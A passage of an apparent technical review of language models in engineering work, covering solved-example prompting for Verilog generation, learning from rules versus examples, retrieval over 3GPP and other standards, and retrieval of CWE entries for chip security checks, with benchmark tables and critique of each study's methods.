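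Collini and colleagues ran every design with and without three solved examples, using the same three for all tasks and models. The examples showed a register with a reset, control logic with several outputs, and a module with adjustable parameters. They came from outside both benchmarks, so they could not leak test answers.

Each model made 20 attempts at every task. From these the researchers estimated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If c of the 20 attempts were correct, then for that task

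pass@k = 1 − C(20 − c, k) ÷ C(20, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. A task with two correct attempts out of 20 has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@10 of 76%, so a high pass@10 is useful only to an engineer who can generate ten circuits and test them all.

With the baseline prompt, the examples had these effects on pass@1:

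| Model | Type | VeriThoughts benchmark, without → with examples | VerilogEval v2, without → with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Commercial | 90.2% → 93.1% | 67.2% → 73.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Commercial | 89.0% → 93.9% | 90.7% → 90.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Commercial | 91.0% → 91.3% | 67.0% → 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Open, general | 62.9% → 7.0% | 20.8% → 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open, general | 41.1% → 16.0% | 20.7% → 9.7% |
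| Qwen2.5-14B | Open, general | 57.9% → 69.1% | 49.4% → 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Open, programming | 61.5% → 58.6% | 31.4% → 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Open, programming | 71.8% → 71.6% | 36.1% → 33.6% |
| VeriReason-3B | Verilog-trained | 53.4% → 61.2% | 24.9% → 31.0% |
| VeriReason-7B | Verilog-trained | 59.1% → 28.7% | 34.4% → 24.9% |
| VeriThoughts-7B | Verilog-trained | 76.4% → 75.3% | 42.5% → 44.3% |
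| VeriThoughts-14B | Verilog-trained | 74.9% → 68.8% | 38.1% → 26.2% |

Adding solved examples to the prompt improved all seven commercial models on the VeriThoughts benchmark, by amounts ranging from 0.1 points for GPT-5 mini to 8.6 points for Gemini 3 Pro (from 87.0% to 95.6%). The structured prompt without any examples raised Gemini 3 Pro to 95.5%, and combining the two added nothing. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash show the same pattern. For these models, the examples probably did little more than show what form the answer should take, which a few lines of instruction could do as well.

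The two smaller Qwen2.5 models did far worse with the examples than without them, but the structured prompt removed much of the loss. On the VeriThoughts benchmark, the loss shrank from 55.9 to 14.4 points for the 3B model and from 25.1 to 0.7 points for the 7B model. VeriReason-7B lost 30.4 points with the baseline prompt and gained 0.4 with the structured one. The models' knowledge of Verilog was the same in both cases, so the layout of the examples must account for most of the loss. Collini and colleagues suggest that longer prompts and the conventions in particular examples made the models more sensitive to mismatches, but they did not sort the failed answers by cause.

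Examples can also lower a model's pass rate on a single attempt while raising its chance of succeeding at least once in ten. With the structured prompt on VerilogEval v2, they lowered Qwen2.5-14B's pass@1 from 43.5% to 29.7% but raised its pass@10 from 61.9% to 63.8%. Collini and colleagues conclude that engineers should test examples on their own model and prompt before adopting them. Their study used only one set of three examples, so it cannot show how much of the losses came from using examples at all and how much from the particular examples chosen.

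### When a better prompt makes a model worse

For some models, the other prompt changes had larger effects than the solved examples did. The next table gives the change in pass@10 on the VeriThoughts benchmark, in points, when the prompt contained no solved examples.

| Model | Baseline | Structured | Structured, reasoning | Refinement | Refinement, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.5% | +1.9 | +2.7 | +0.2 | −4.2 |
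| GPT-5 mini | 97.2% | +0.1 | 0.0 | −5.1 | −5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 82.0% | +2.3 | +6.5 | +7.6 | +3.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 (16B) | 86.0% | −34.0 | +3.8 | −3.0 | +3.5 |
| VeriReason-3B | 77.5% | +11.8 | +14.9 | −15.0 | +4.7 |
| VeriReason-7B | 86.7% | +2.2 | +6.2 | −38.3 | +2.8 |
| VeriThoughts-7B | 95.6% | −16.6 | −27.8 | −25.3 | −39.4 |
| VeriThoughts-14B | 95.3% | −28.5 | −34.7 | −29.4 | −32.8 |

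Structure had little effect on the commercial models, and refinement was the riskiest change overall. GPT-5 mini's pass@1 fell from 92.5% to 51.4% when it had to rewrite the specification first, because it added an unrequested testbench (test code) that made the automatic check fail. Its scores returned to the usual level once Collini and colleagues removed the extra code. Without that step, the formatting problem would have looked like a large loss of skill.

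The two VeriThoughts models got worse with every change, on both benchmarks. VeriThoughts-7B solved 76.4% of tasks on the first attempt with the baseline prompt and 14.6% with refinement and reasoning. Collini and colleagues attribute this to training, in which they say the models learned to answer in one rigid format and lost much of their general ability to follow instructions (catastrophic forgetting). This fits the scores, but the paper is inconsistent about the cause. The discussion attributes the loss to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for good answers, but the list of models describes the VeriThoughts models as trained only on worked answers. The VeriReason models did have reinforcement learning, and they coped well with structure and with reasoning, though VeriReason-7B lost 38.3 points when it had to refine the specification without reasoning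 first.

The training still helped. On the first attempt at the VeriThoughts benchmark, VeriThoughts-7B with the plain prompt beat every open general or programming model under every prompt design. With ten attempts, Qwen2.5-14B, a general model twice the size, nearly matched it using the structured prompt with reasoning (94.3% against 95.6%), and on VerilogEval v2 it was ahead (68.6% against 66.5%). The VeriThoughts models did best on the VeriThoughts benchmark, which suggests that part of their advantage comes from familiarity with that style of task.

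Collini and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly rewrite the instructions for Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4.1 nano, guided by results on 125 separate problems. The final prompts did no better than the structured prompt with reasoning. They take this as evidence of a capacity ceiling, meaning that no wording can supply hardware knowledge the model lacks, though the evidence comes from only two small or cheap models.

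Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the kinds of mistake still differ between models. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?*, ran models on the original VerilogEval in a single turn, without tools or feedback. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 90.8% of attempts and GPT-5.4 passed 81.7%. Gemini 3 Pro failed 29.3% of its attempts because of syntax errors, while GPT-5.4 failed only 1.2% that way and 16.6% because its code compiled but described the wrong circuit. Solved examples that show the expected form could plausibly help with syntax errors but are less likely to fix a misunderstood circuit. There appears to be no published test of this on the leading models of 2026.

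### Learning from rules or from examples

Engineering documents contain both rules and worked examples, and it would help to know which of the two a model learns from. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer et al., 2023) offers some evidence. It tests models on translating between English and Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. The models work from several hundred pages of a linguist's reference material, including a word list and a grammar with explanations and example sentences.

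The chrF metric rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of characters it shares with a correct one. The best model's translations scored 44.7 from Kalamang into English and 45.8 in the other direction. A person who had learned Kalamang from the same material scored 51.6 and 57.0. The result seemed to show that a model could learn a language largely by reading its rules.

In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Aycock and colleagues compared prompts containing a Kalamang grammar book's parallel sentences (examples with their translations) with prompts containing its grammatical explanations. Almost all the improvement in translation came from the parallel sentences, and tests with Nepali and Guarani gave similar results. A conventional translation model that they fine-tuned did about as well as a language model given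 the whole book. Grammatical information did help with two other tasks, judging whether a sentence was grammatical and labelling the parts of each word.

Among engineering tasks, translation most resembles converting one form of text into another, such as writing a configuration file from a requirement. For such tasks, the worked examples in a manual may be its most useful part, and an engineer who shortens the manual to fit a prompt should not cut them first. Checking a design against a standard is closer to judging whether a sentence is grammatical, where the rules helped.

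Models may still be able to use written rules despite this finding. Translation scores rise gradually as more words match, while an 8-hour limit on a session key is a single fact that may not appear in any worked example. A grammar also has hundreds of interacting rules, whereas an engineering question often depends on one or two clauses.

The benchmark *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) compares stated rules with demonstrations directly. It uses invented rules for computer tasks, such as an arbitrary naming format, and gives each rule either as text or as a video of a person applying it without stating it. On 110 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 81.8% of runs with both text and video. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 75.5% with text and 77.3% with video, while the weaker DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash managed 23.6% with text and 14.5% with video. With no rule, success was at most 8%. The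 leading models can evidently learn a short rule either way, but weaker ones do better with text.

Liu and colleagues also wrote three versions of each rule, each requiring different behaviour in the same situation. GPT-6 Astra followed all three on 38% of the computer tasks, half its success rate when tested with a single version. A test with only one version of a rule cannot distinguish a model that follows the rule from one that would have behaved that way without it.

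### Working from unfamiliar documents

Engineering documents contain many rules at once, and *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known test of how models handle this. Its 1,899 tasks depend on 500 documents that experts wrote or adapted, including technical standards, product manuals and the laws of fictional countries. Without the document, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. Each task has 16.6 checks on average, and an answer counts only if it passes all of them.

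One of the documents describes the software commands for an invented fleet of delivery drones. The user asks for an urgent flight with hazardous cargo and tells the model to bypass the safety checks with a command that does not exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but its safe alternative left out the documented request for airspace clearance and did not fill in the drone's number or destination. It passed two of the task's four checks and so failed the task.

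Scores have risen since the first results in February 2026, but no published result reaches 40%:

| Model | Tasks solved | Published |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.3% | August 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.8% | August 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with lessons from earlier tasks | 34.5% | August 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9% | September 2026 |
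| Qwen3.8 | 23.9% | September 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | 27.0% | September 2026 |
| Hy4-preview | 27.6% | September 2026 |

The August scores come from *Evo-Harness* and the September ones from *Learning to Learn from Context* (AllSpark Team, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5's score differs by six points between two of the papers, so small gaps between rows from different months mean little. The gain from lessons depended on detailed feedback. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 29.5% to 34.0% when the lessons drew on the grader's explanations, but only to 29.9% when it was told only whether it had passed. There appear to be no published CL-bench scores for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, which would probably do better. *MMCL-Bench*, released in May 2026, extends the idea to rules that a model must learn from images, screenshots and videos.

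The low scores partly reflect the strict marking. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 passed 76.0% of the individual checks but only 22.6% of the tasks. Of 281 tasks that failed by a single check, 75.3% missed a local requirement on the form or handling of the answer, such as a prescribed label. In one example, the manual for an event-logging system requires an exact warning flag whenever an event number is missing, so a model that notices the gap but omits the flag still fails.

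Only 23.3% of these local requirements could be inferred from the user's question, but 95.5% could be traced to the document. Zhong and colleagues therefore had the model list the document's requirements before answering, which raised GPT-5.1's score to 26.1%. Checking the draft against the list and repairing it raised the score to 28.1%. A list from a different task lowered the score below the starting point, so the gain came from the list's content, not the extra steps.

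### How examples mislead

A model can copy an example instead of learning from it. In *ICLWorld*, Liu and colleagues tested agents in the situation shown in a video and in a new one that followed the same rule. The weaker agents lost most of their success with video in the new situation, so they had been repeating what the person in the video did. A threat model or circuit copied this way may look complete but refer to the wrong component.

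Examples can also mislead a model by leaving out a category, such as repudiation in the 5G prompts, because the model could infer that the category never applies. They can also lead a model to give more wrong answers, as they did for one of the Llama models. A score that combines precision and recall may then rise even though the engineer has more false alarms to investigate.

The hardest fault to notice is a prompt that contains a test answer, as the near-duplicate 5G example did. Choosing the most similar solved example for each question makes this more likely. Tuning the examples on the same cases used for the final score is a milder form of the same problem.

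Public documents cause a related leak, because a model may have learned the answers in training. The AllSpark Team checked for this while building training material for *Learning to Learn from Context*. One model correctly answered every question about a well-known technical standard with no document in its prompt. After the team changed the names and numbers in the standard, the model scored close to zero.

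## Retrieving passages from standards and specifications

A model that did not learn a standard in training needs the relevant clauses in its prompt, and a person or a program has to find them. *DeepSpecs* (Manvattira, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,137 specifications from 3GPP's archive for Releases 17 and 18 of the mobile-network standards alone. The basic pipeline cuts the documents into passages, indexes them and adds the best matches to the prompt. It works well on encyclopedia articles, which can mostly be understood on their own, but it has four kinds of problems with engineering standards.

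Clauses in standards refer to each other instead of repeating text. For example, the radio specification TS 38.211 may define a feature while TS 38.214 gives the conditions for using it. A search for the feature finds the definition, but it may rank the conditions too low to include in the prompt because they may be worded quite differently.

Successive releases of a document contain nearly the same text, so a search can return the wrong version. Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025), in *VersionRAG*, give an example from PyTorch, a software library that gained a new setting in version 2.1. When they asked for the setting's default value in version 2.0, which does not have it, the search ranked the 2.0 page last of seven. The pages for later versions all describe the setting, and the version number hardly affected the question's embedding.

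Many of the requirements are in tables and drawings. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (Russo, Bombini and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of railway specifications in which one document is 701 pages long and some tables run over several pages. A program that splits the text every few hundred words separates the later rows of such tables from their column headings and loses the drawings entirely.

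Engineers use exact terms. In *Exploring Structural Complexity in Normative RAG with Graph-based approaches*, Al Masoud, Arazzi and colleagues (2026) point out that embeddings can miss precise keywords because they match general meaning. "TS 38.211" and "TS 38.214" may have almost the same embedding, though they are different documents.

### How DeepSpecs searches 5G specifications

Manvattira and colleagues designed DeepSpecs to deal with references and releases. Before anyone asks a question, the system builds three databases:

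- Specifications: a program cuts each document at its clause boundaries and labels every clause with its specification number, clause number, version and date.
- Changes: the program sorts the versions of each clause by date, compares each with the next, and stores the lines that someone added, removed or modified. The first version of a clause counts as an addition, so the system can look up when a feature appeared.
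- Change requests: 3GPP amends a specification only after approving a form that gives the change, the reason for it and the consequences of rejecting it. The specifications leave the reasons out. DeepSpecs stores each change from 997 approved requests together with its own reason and consequences.

The system then handles a question in five steps:

1. A language model writes a hypothetical answer, and the system searches the specifications with that answer's embedding. This technique, called HyDE, helps because an invented answer resembles the wording of a specification more than a short question does, even if its facts are wrong.
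2. A pattern-matching program picks out every reference in the clauses found, such as a mention of clause 5.1.6.4 of TS 38.214, and fetches that clause by its numbers. The wording of the clause does not matter at this step.
3. If the fetched clause refers to others, the program follows those too, up to a fixed depth (two in the tests). It ranks everything it has collected by similarity to the question and keeps the best.
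4. To explain a change, the system looks for a specification number in the question. If it finds none, it takes the number from the most similar entry in the change database. It then ranks only the change requests for that specification.
5. The answering model receives four clauses from the first search, three referenced clauses and three passages from change requests.

The method depends on regular documents. Manvattira and colleagues acknowledge that unusual clause numbering or an oddly worded reference can break the links.

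### What DeepSpecs gained

The first test set has 573 questions from practice. Of these, 102 come from telecomHall, a forum for telecom engineers, and the researchers wrote the other 471 from the pages of ShareTechnote, an educational site. Three volunteers with advanced backgrounds in mobile networks checked all 573. The second set has 350 questions about why specifications changed. A language model wrote these from change requests, and people reviewed them.

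GPT-4o was the judge. It compared each answer with the one that GPT-4o itself gave without documents, had a reference answer to go by, and saw each pair in both orders. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which it preferred the system's answer. When experts judged 144 of the pairs again, they agreed with it 92.4% of the time. The comparison system was Chat3GPP, an earlier retrieval system for 3GPP documents that combines keyword and embedding search. Both systems supplied ten passages. These are the win rates on the 573 practitioner questions:

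| Answering model | No documents | Chat3GPP | DeepSpecs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% (by definition) | 62.5% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 48.6% | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.4% | 67.3% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.6% | 82.9% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.2% | 93.7% | 95.4% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary document retrieval, which added 12.5 points for GPT-4o and 6.5 for GPT-4.1. Special handling of references and changes added another 5.6 points for GPT-4o and 1.7 for GPT-4.1.

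A win rate measures how often the judge preferred a system's answers, but a preferred answer may still be wrong. GPT-4.1 without documents had a higher win rate than GPT-4o with DeepSpecs, and its answers were also about 40% longer, which may have helped it win. Manvattira and colleagues therefore also scored answers out of 5 against marking schemes that a model drafted and experts corrected. With DeepSpecs, GPT-4.1's average rose from 2.67 to 3.29, still missing about a third of the marks.

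The researchers tested the two main parts of DeepSpecs separately, though they did not remove its parts one at a time. To test how it handles references, they collected 903 from ten specifications and kept those that a model had judged helpful and experts had confirmed. When each system retrieved five passages, DeepSpecs found 70.6% of the helpful references and Chat3GPP found 23.3%. Only 18.8% of the passages from DeepSpecs and 7.1% of those from Chat3GPP were on the list of helpful references. This test favours a program that follows references, because the right answers were all references.

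DeepSpecs answered the 350 change questions with reference-following turned off. With GPT-4o, it had a win rate of 77.0%, against 59.3% for Chat3GPP. The comparison favours DeepSpecs because the questions came from approved change requests for Releases 17 and 18, and its database contains approved change requests for the same releases. DeepSpecs could usually find the text from which the model had written the question, whereas Chat3GPP, which was built to search specifications, had little chance of finding the reasons for changes. The result shows that storing these reasons lets a system explain changes, but it is weaker evidence of how often an engineer would need such explanations.

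### Filtering by release

A program can filter passages by metadata such as release number or date. Passages with the wrong metadata then cannot reach the prompt, however closely their wording matches the query.

Stuhlmann and colleagues measured the effect with 869 questions about 882 versions of software documents. With GPT-5.4 mini, plain embedding search gave 40.5% correct answers, and filtering by document and version raised this to 85.5%. Their full system, which also stores the differences between versions, reached 94.4%. On amended British legislation, the full system raised accuracy from 24.5% to 74.8%. GPT-5.4 marked the answers. After checking 306 of its software verdicts by hand, the researchers estimated that it was wrong on 2.5% of the answers it accepted and 5.5% of those it rejected.

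The stored differences help with questions such as "When did this option first appear?" Often no document states the answer, because one version lacks the option and the next has it. Accuracy on such questions was 86% with the stored differences and 59% without them. The change database in DeepSpecs serves the same purpose.

Stuhlmann and colleagues assumed that versions follow each other in a single line, but 3GPP maintains several releases of its standards in parallel, so a correction to Release 16 can come out after Release 17. Dong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Revision Is the Evidence*, organised 198,553 change requests into a graph, and 11.8% of the clause versions in it were corrections to a release that 3GPP had already frozen. A filter that picks the newest text would therefore often pick the wrong version. Dong and colleagues count a clause version as current only if it belongs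 to the release the engineer is working to and was in force on the date of the question.

SpecGuard retrieves the clause version in force for the stated release and date, follows links between clauses, and lists their revisions in order. With the small Qwen3-8B writing the answers, it got 75.2% of 1,240 questions about how clauses relate and change exactly right. Plain retrieval got 29.0%, and adding only the clause version in force raised that to 44.1%. A further test asked about 300 revised clauses as of the day before and the day after the new text appeared. SpecGuard cited the right version both times in 96.3% of cases, while a much larger model (235 billion weights) that received the same part of the clause graph as plain text did so in 84.3%.

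Filtering passages by release requires knowing which release the question concerns, and engineers often leave it out. Dong and colleagues put the release and date at the top of every question. *TelcoAI* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a system from Amazon Web Services and Bouygues Telecom, uses a language model to extract the release and specification numbers from the question, which works only if the engineer mentioned them. In an engineering tool, a compulsory field for the release would be simpler than either approach. TelcoAI retrieves 40 passages, then discards those with the wrong labels and keeps the best five of the rest, so nothing useful would remain if all 40 came from other releases. SpecGuard avoids this by excluding later documents before it scores any passage.

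### Merging a keyword ranking with an embedding ranking

Most systems for standards combine keyword search, which is good at matching exact terms, with embeddings, which handle paraphrases better. Dong and colleagues found that embeddings alone did worse than BM25, the standard keyword formula, on both expert-written and model-written questions. Russo and colleagues found that combining the two methods beat embedding search alone on every measure they used.

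Adding the two scores together does not work well, because BM25 scores have no upper limit and embedding similarities usually lie between −1 and 1. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by using only each passage's position in each ranking:

fused score = sum over searches of 1 ÷ (k + rank)

The constant k is usually 60, the value in SpecGuard. Suppose an engineer searches for the lifetime of a session key. Passage A ranks 1st in the keyword search and 5th in the embedding search, and passage B ranks 2nd in both:

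A: 1/61 + 1/65 = 0.0164 + 0.0154 = 0.0318

B: 1/62 + 1/62 = 0.0161 + 0.0161 = 0.0323

B wins because two good positions are worth slightly more than one excellent and one fair position. This depends on k. With k = 0, A would score 1.2 and B would score 1. They tie at k = 1, and B wins for any larger value.

A large k has a drawback for engineering. With k = 60, a passage that only one search returns can score at most 1/61, or 0.0164, while a passage that ranks 61st in both searches scores 2/121, or 0.0165. If the embedding search misses the clause that names the exact parameter in the question, that clause could therefore rank below a vaguely related one. Fetching clauses directly by number, as DeepSpecs does, avoids this.

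Many systems also add a reranker, a model that reads the question together with each top-ranked passage and scores how well they match. *GEMS-RAG* (Azad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used one to search the US manual of traffic signs, signals and road markings. Removing the reranker lowered the system's overall score by 4.65 points out of 100, while removing either of two other parts lowered it by less than a quarter of a point.

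### Cutting along the document's own structure

Al Masoud and colleagues tested whether an index should follow the structure of a standard. They used about 50 documents, some 3,000 pages in total, from a series by ETSI, the European telecom standards body, on the electromagnetic compatibility of radio equipment. One index contained passages of up to 300 words, cut without regard to headings. Another used the official sections as passages, and a third did the same but with sections longer than 300 words split. They compared eight configurations on more than 800 questions.

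Dividing documents at section boundaries improved precision and moved the first relevant passage nearer the top of the results, but it had no statistically significant effect on recall, the share of relevant passages that the search found. Rank fusion had the same effect, and it could not have improved recall here because it only reordered candidates that the keyword search had already chosen. Adding passages linked by references or by the section hierarchy did not help. The researchers judged dividing by section and splitting the long sections to be the best compromise.

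This seems to conflict with DeepSpecs, where following references tripled recall. The questions probably explain the difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote each ETSI question from a single piece of text and had to quote the words that answered it, so there was no need to find a second clause. Al Masoud and colleagues call for tests that draw on distant passages. Their study did not judge answers, and it counted a retrieved passage as right if it contained at least 75% of the quoted words.

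Studies also disagree about GraphRAG, in which a language model extracts entities and relationships from the text and links them in a graph. On the traffic manual, it found the right evidence much less often than BM25 did. On the software documents, it answered 24.1% of questions correctly with GPT-5.4 mini, against 40.5% for plain embedding search. But on Dong and colleagues' questions about 3GPP clauses, it beat plain retrieval by 48.5% to 28.8%, and it reached 55.6% when they replaced the extracted relationships with ones from the change requests. Links that the standards body recorded seem more useful than links that a model extracts.

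### Tables and drawings

Russo and colleagues built their system for NIER Engineering, an Italian company that works on railway signalling. It covers three specifications for the European rail traffic management system. It runs on the company's own computers, because non-disclosure agreements are common in the industry and the engineers wanted full control of their data. Five employees who had no experience with generative AI and had not helped to design the system rated its answers from 1 (worst) to 4 in three rounds:

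| Version of the system | Answers rated 1 | Answers rated 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 44% | 23% | about 2.2 |
| Second | 30% | 39% | 2.69 |
| Third | 15% | 62% | 3.21 |

The first average is a recalculation from the shares of each rating. Russo and colleagues give 1.25, which does not fit those shares.

For the second version, the developers added keyword search and told the model to reason step by step. For the third, they stored every table as its own passage, with its caption and a short human-written overview, and switched to a newer model. They changed several things in each round, so it is unclear from the ratings which change helped. They also did not compare the system with another one, or with engineers searching the documents themselves. The testers still reported poor answers on very long tables and on questions that combine scattered clauses. The developers had left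 out all drawings at the start, in early 2024, because small models handled images badly then.

TelcoAI makes tables and diagrams searchable by having a language model describe each one in words and adding the description to the surrounding passage. The answering model also receives the original image. *From PDF to Evidence* (2026) reports that, on clinical guidelines, keeping tables and flowcharts whole found as much of the evidence as retrieving entire pages, with 3.8 times less text. The study did not test how well a model answers questions from the retrieved text.

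Azad and colleagues carried out the most recent test with drawings. They indexed the 485 figures and 68 tables of the traffic manual and wrote 150 questions, 85 of which need a figure or a table. Of the twelve models they tested, Claude Fable 5 did best, with full marks on 80.0% of the questions. It got full marks on 90.0% of the table questions, 83.3% of the figure questions and 75.0% of the text-only questions. With 30 to 60 questions in each group, these differences are uncertain, but tables and drawings were evidently not its main difficulty. GPT-5.6 helped to build the test and also marked the answers, and people checked only its uncertain verdicts. No published test of standards retrieval appears to cover Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra.

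### Finding the right clause and answering correctly

A system can retrieve the right clause and still give a wrong or incomplete answer. On the traffic manual, the search returned at least one relevant passage in its first five results for 87% to 88% of questions. Claude Fable 5's conclusions were seldom wrong, but it lost most of its marks by omitting definitions, exceptions, quantities or citations. One relevant passage may not contain all of those details, and less than half of the retrieved text was relevant.

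Ghosh and colleagues scored retrieval and answers separately. They took 41 questions with expert answers and had Llama 3.3 70B break each expert answer into individual facts. They then measured how many of these facts were in the retrieved passages and how many were in the final answer, adding one part of TelcoAI at a time:

| Part added | Facts in the passages | Facts in the answer |
|---|---|---|
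| Plain pipeline | 60% | 63% |
| Cutting at section boundaries | 73% | 72% |
| Splitting the question into smaller ones | 77% | 74% |
| Adding the parent section | 78% | 75% |
| Combining keyword and embedding search | 79% | 78% |
| Reranking | 80% | 79% |
| Filtering by release and specification | 81% | 82% |
| Including images | 83% | 87% |

The answers sometimes contain more of the facts than the passages do because the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also used its stored knowledge. Without any documents, it gave 42% of the facts. The score does not fall when a complete answer also includes a wrong statement. With only 41 questions, differences of a point or two mean little, but the gain from splitting documents at section boundaries is large enough to take seriously.

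Dong and colleagues changed only the layout of the retrieved material. Qwen3-8B answered 51.7% of the questions correctly when the records were in no particular order, 60.3% when they were in order of approval date, and 73.4% when each clause's revisions were grouped in sequence. A score for retrieval alone would have been the same in all three cases.

### Questions that come from the same documents

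Writing test questions is slow, so researchers often have a model write them from the documents the system will search. These questions tend to share words with the source passage, and often one passage is enough to answer them. Both tendencies make retrieval look better than it would be in practice.

Dong and colleagues measured part of this effect. Their graph of changes had supplied both the questions and the answer key, so annotators checked every answer against the specifications without using the graph, and corrected 46 of the 1,240. SpecGuard's score then fell by 1.9 points, because it had been repeating the graph's errors, while its strongest competitor's fell by 0.4 points. SpecGuard still led on 150 questions that experts wrote without access to the graph, but both systems scored lower than on the original questions. SpecGuard scored 68.7% instead of 75.2%, and the competitor scored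 57.3% instead of 67.2%.

Model-written questions are not always easier than expert ones. TelcoAI's answers contained 87% of the facts for the expert questions and 85% for a model-written set that experts had checked. The plain pipeline also did worse on the model-written set.

The railway test used the most realistic questions, since the company's own engineers had written 68 of the 108 in the first round. A team that wants a similar test can collect questions its engineers have already had to answer and record the clause and release containing each answer.

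## Retrieving security knowledge for threat models and chip checks

An entry in a security catalogue describes a problem that some designs have, so a model that retrieves one must still judge whether a particular design has that problem. A clause retrieved from a standard, by contrast, can often answer a question by itself. Pourhanifeh and colleagues gave their models threats from a published survey and asked only which categories applied. A defender starts with a design and no list of threats, and so must first identify them.

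*Facilitating Threat Modeling by Leveraging Large Language Models* (Elsharef, Zeng and Gu, 2024) organises threat modelling around four questions that security practitioners commonly use: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the job was good enough. Retrieval mostly helps with the second question. The engineer then plans a test for each threat that seems to apply, and loses time on any that turn out not to.

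A model tends to raise more false alarms when it has to judge more catalogue entries. Suppose one entry out of 50 applies to a design, and the model accepts applicable entries 90% of the time and inapplicable ones 10% of the time. If it judges all 50, it will report 0.9 real problems and 4.9 false ones on average. If a search first narrows the list to ten entries that include the right one, the average number of false reports falls to 0.9, but about half of the reports are still false.

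### Matching chip designs to known weaknesses

Most chip studies use the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of flaw maintained by the MITRE Corporation. One entry, for example, covers memory that still holds sensitive data when another part of the system reuses it. Hasan, Airehenbuwa and colleagues (2026), in *SecureRAG-RTL*, built a system that searches 50 hardware entries in four steps:

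1. A model rewrites each entry as a short summary with keywords, and GPT-5 adds two code samples, one flawed and one secure.
2. For each new design, a model summarises what the circuit does, and a program picks out significant terms such as "key" or the name of a debugging interface.
3. The system embeds the summary and the terms, gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and retrieves the ten most similar entries.
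4. A model receives the code, the summary and the entries. For each entry it answers yes or no, quotes the code at fault and explains its answer.

The researchers tested 18 models on 14 designs based on a 2021 hardware security contest. Each design had one labelled flaw of a different type. The baseline prompt contained no catalogue entries.

| Model | Flaws found without retrieval (of 14) | With retrieval |
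|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 3B | 3 | 7 |
| Falcon 3 3B | 2 | 6 |
| Granite 4.0 Micro 3B | 2 | 6 |
| Phi 3 Mini 3.8B | 1 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3 | 9 |
| Code Llama 7B | 4 | 7 |
| StarCoder 2 7B | 4 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 4 | 6 |
| Mistral v0.3 7B | 3 | 6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 5 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 5 | 12 |
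| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | 8 | 12 |

Every model found more flaws with retrieval, but the results only partly support Hasan and colleagues' conclusion that small models benefit most and can replace large ones with negligible loss. Small models nearly tripled their average, but from a very low start. The six large models gained the most points (40, against 26 for the small ones), and the best small model still missed five flaws that Gemini 2.5 Pro found. The small models also relied on summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. With those summaries, the search put the right entry among its first ten results for all 14 designs, but with the small models' own summaries it did so for only three to seven.

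The study gives no false-alarm rate. The researchers prompted the models to base their answers on evidence in the code, and the paper includes one example of a model rejecting an entry because the module stores nothing that would need clearing. But every test design had a flaw, and the researchers did not count how many of the other nine entries a model accepted. Detection appears to depend only on the labelled flaw. If so, a program that answered yes to all ten entries for every design could find all 14 flaws while raising up to 126 false alarms. The data set includes a corrected version of every design, which the researchers could have used to measure false alarms.

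A model can also name the right weakness without finding the fault. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a perfect detection score, but for six of the 14 designs the code it quoted overlapped with less than 50% of the reference code, including one design with 4% overlap. In some cases it may have quoted a longer stretch of code, or given the right label for the wrong reason.

### What a catalogue adds for the leading models

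Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SecRTL-Bench*, ran a much larger test in November 2026 on nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They inserted 413 flaws into 270 open-source designs and confirmed by simulation that each caused a security violation. The models had to determine whether a design was flawed, name up to five candidate weaknesses, point to the faulty lines and repair them, both with and without a searchable copy of the hardware CWE entries.

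The score for naming is 1 if the right weakness comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and so on, and 0 if it is not among the five. Locating uses F1 over lines of code, and repair is the share of flaws that a model fixed without breaking the circuit. All three are averages in per cent:

| Model | Naming, without → with catalogue | Locating | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14.6 → 36.3 | 35.0 → 36.1 | 54.5 → 60.5 |
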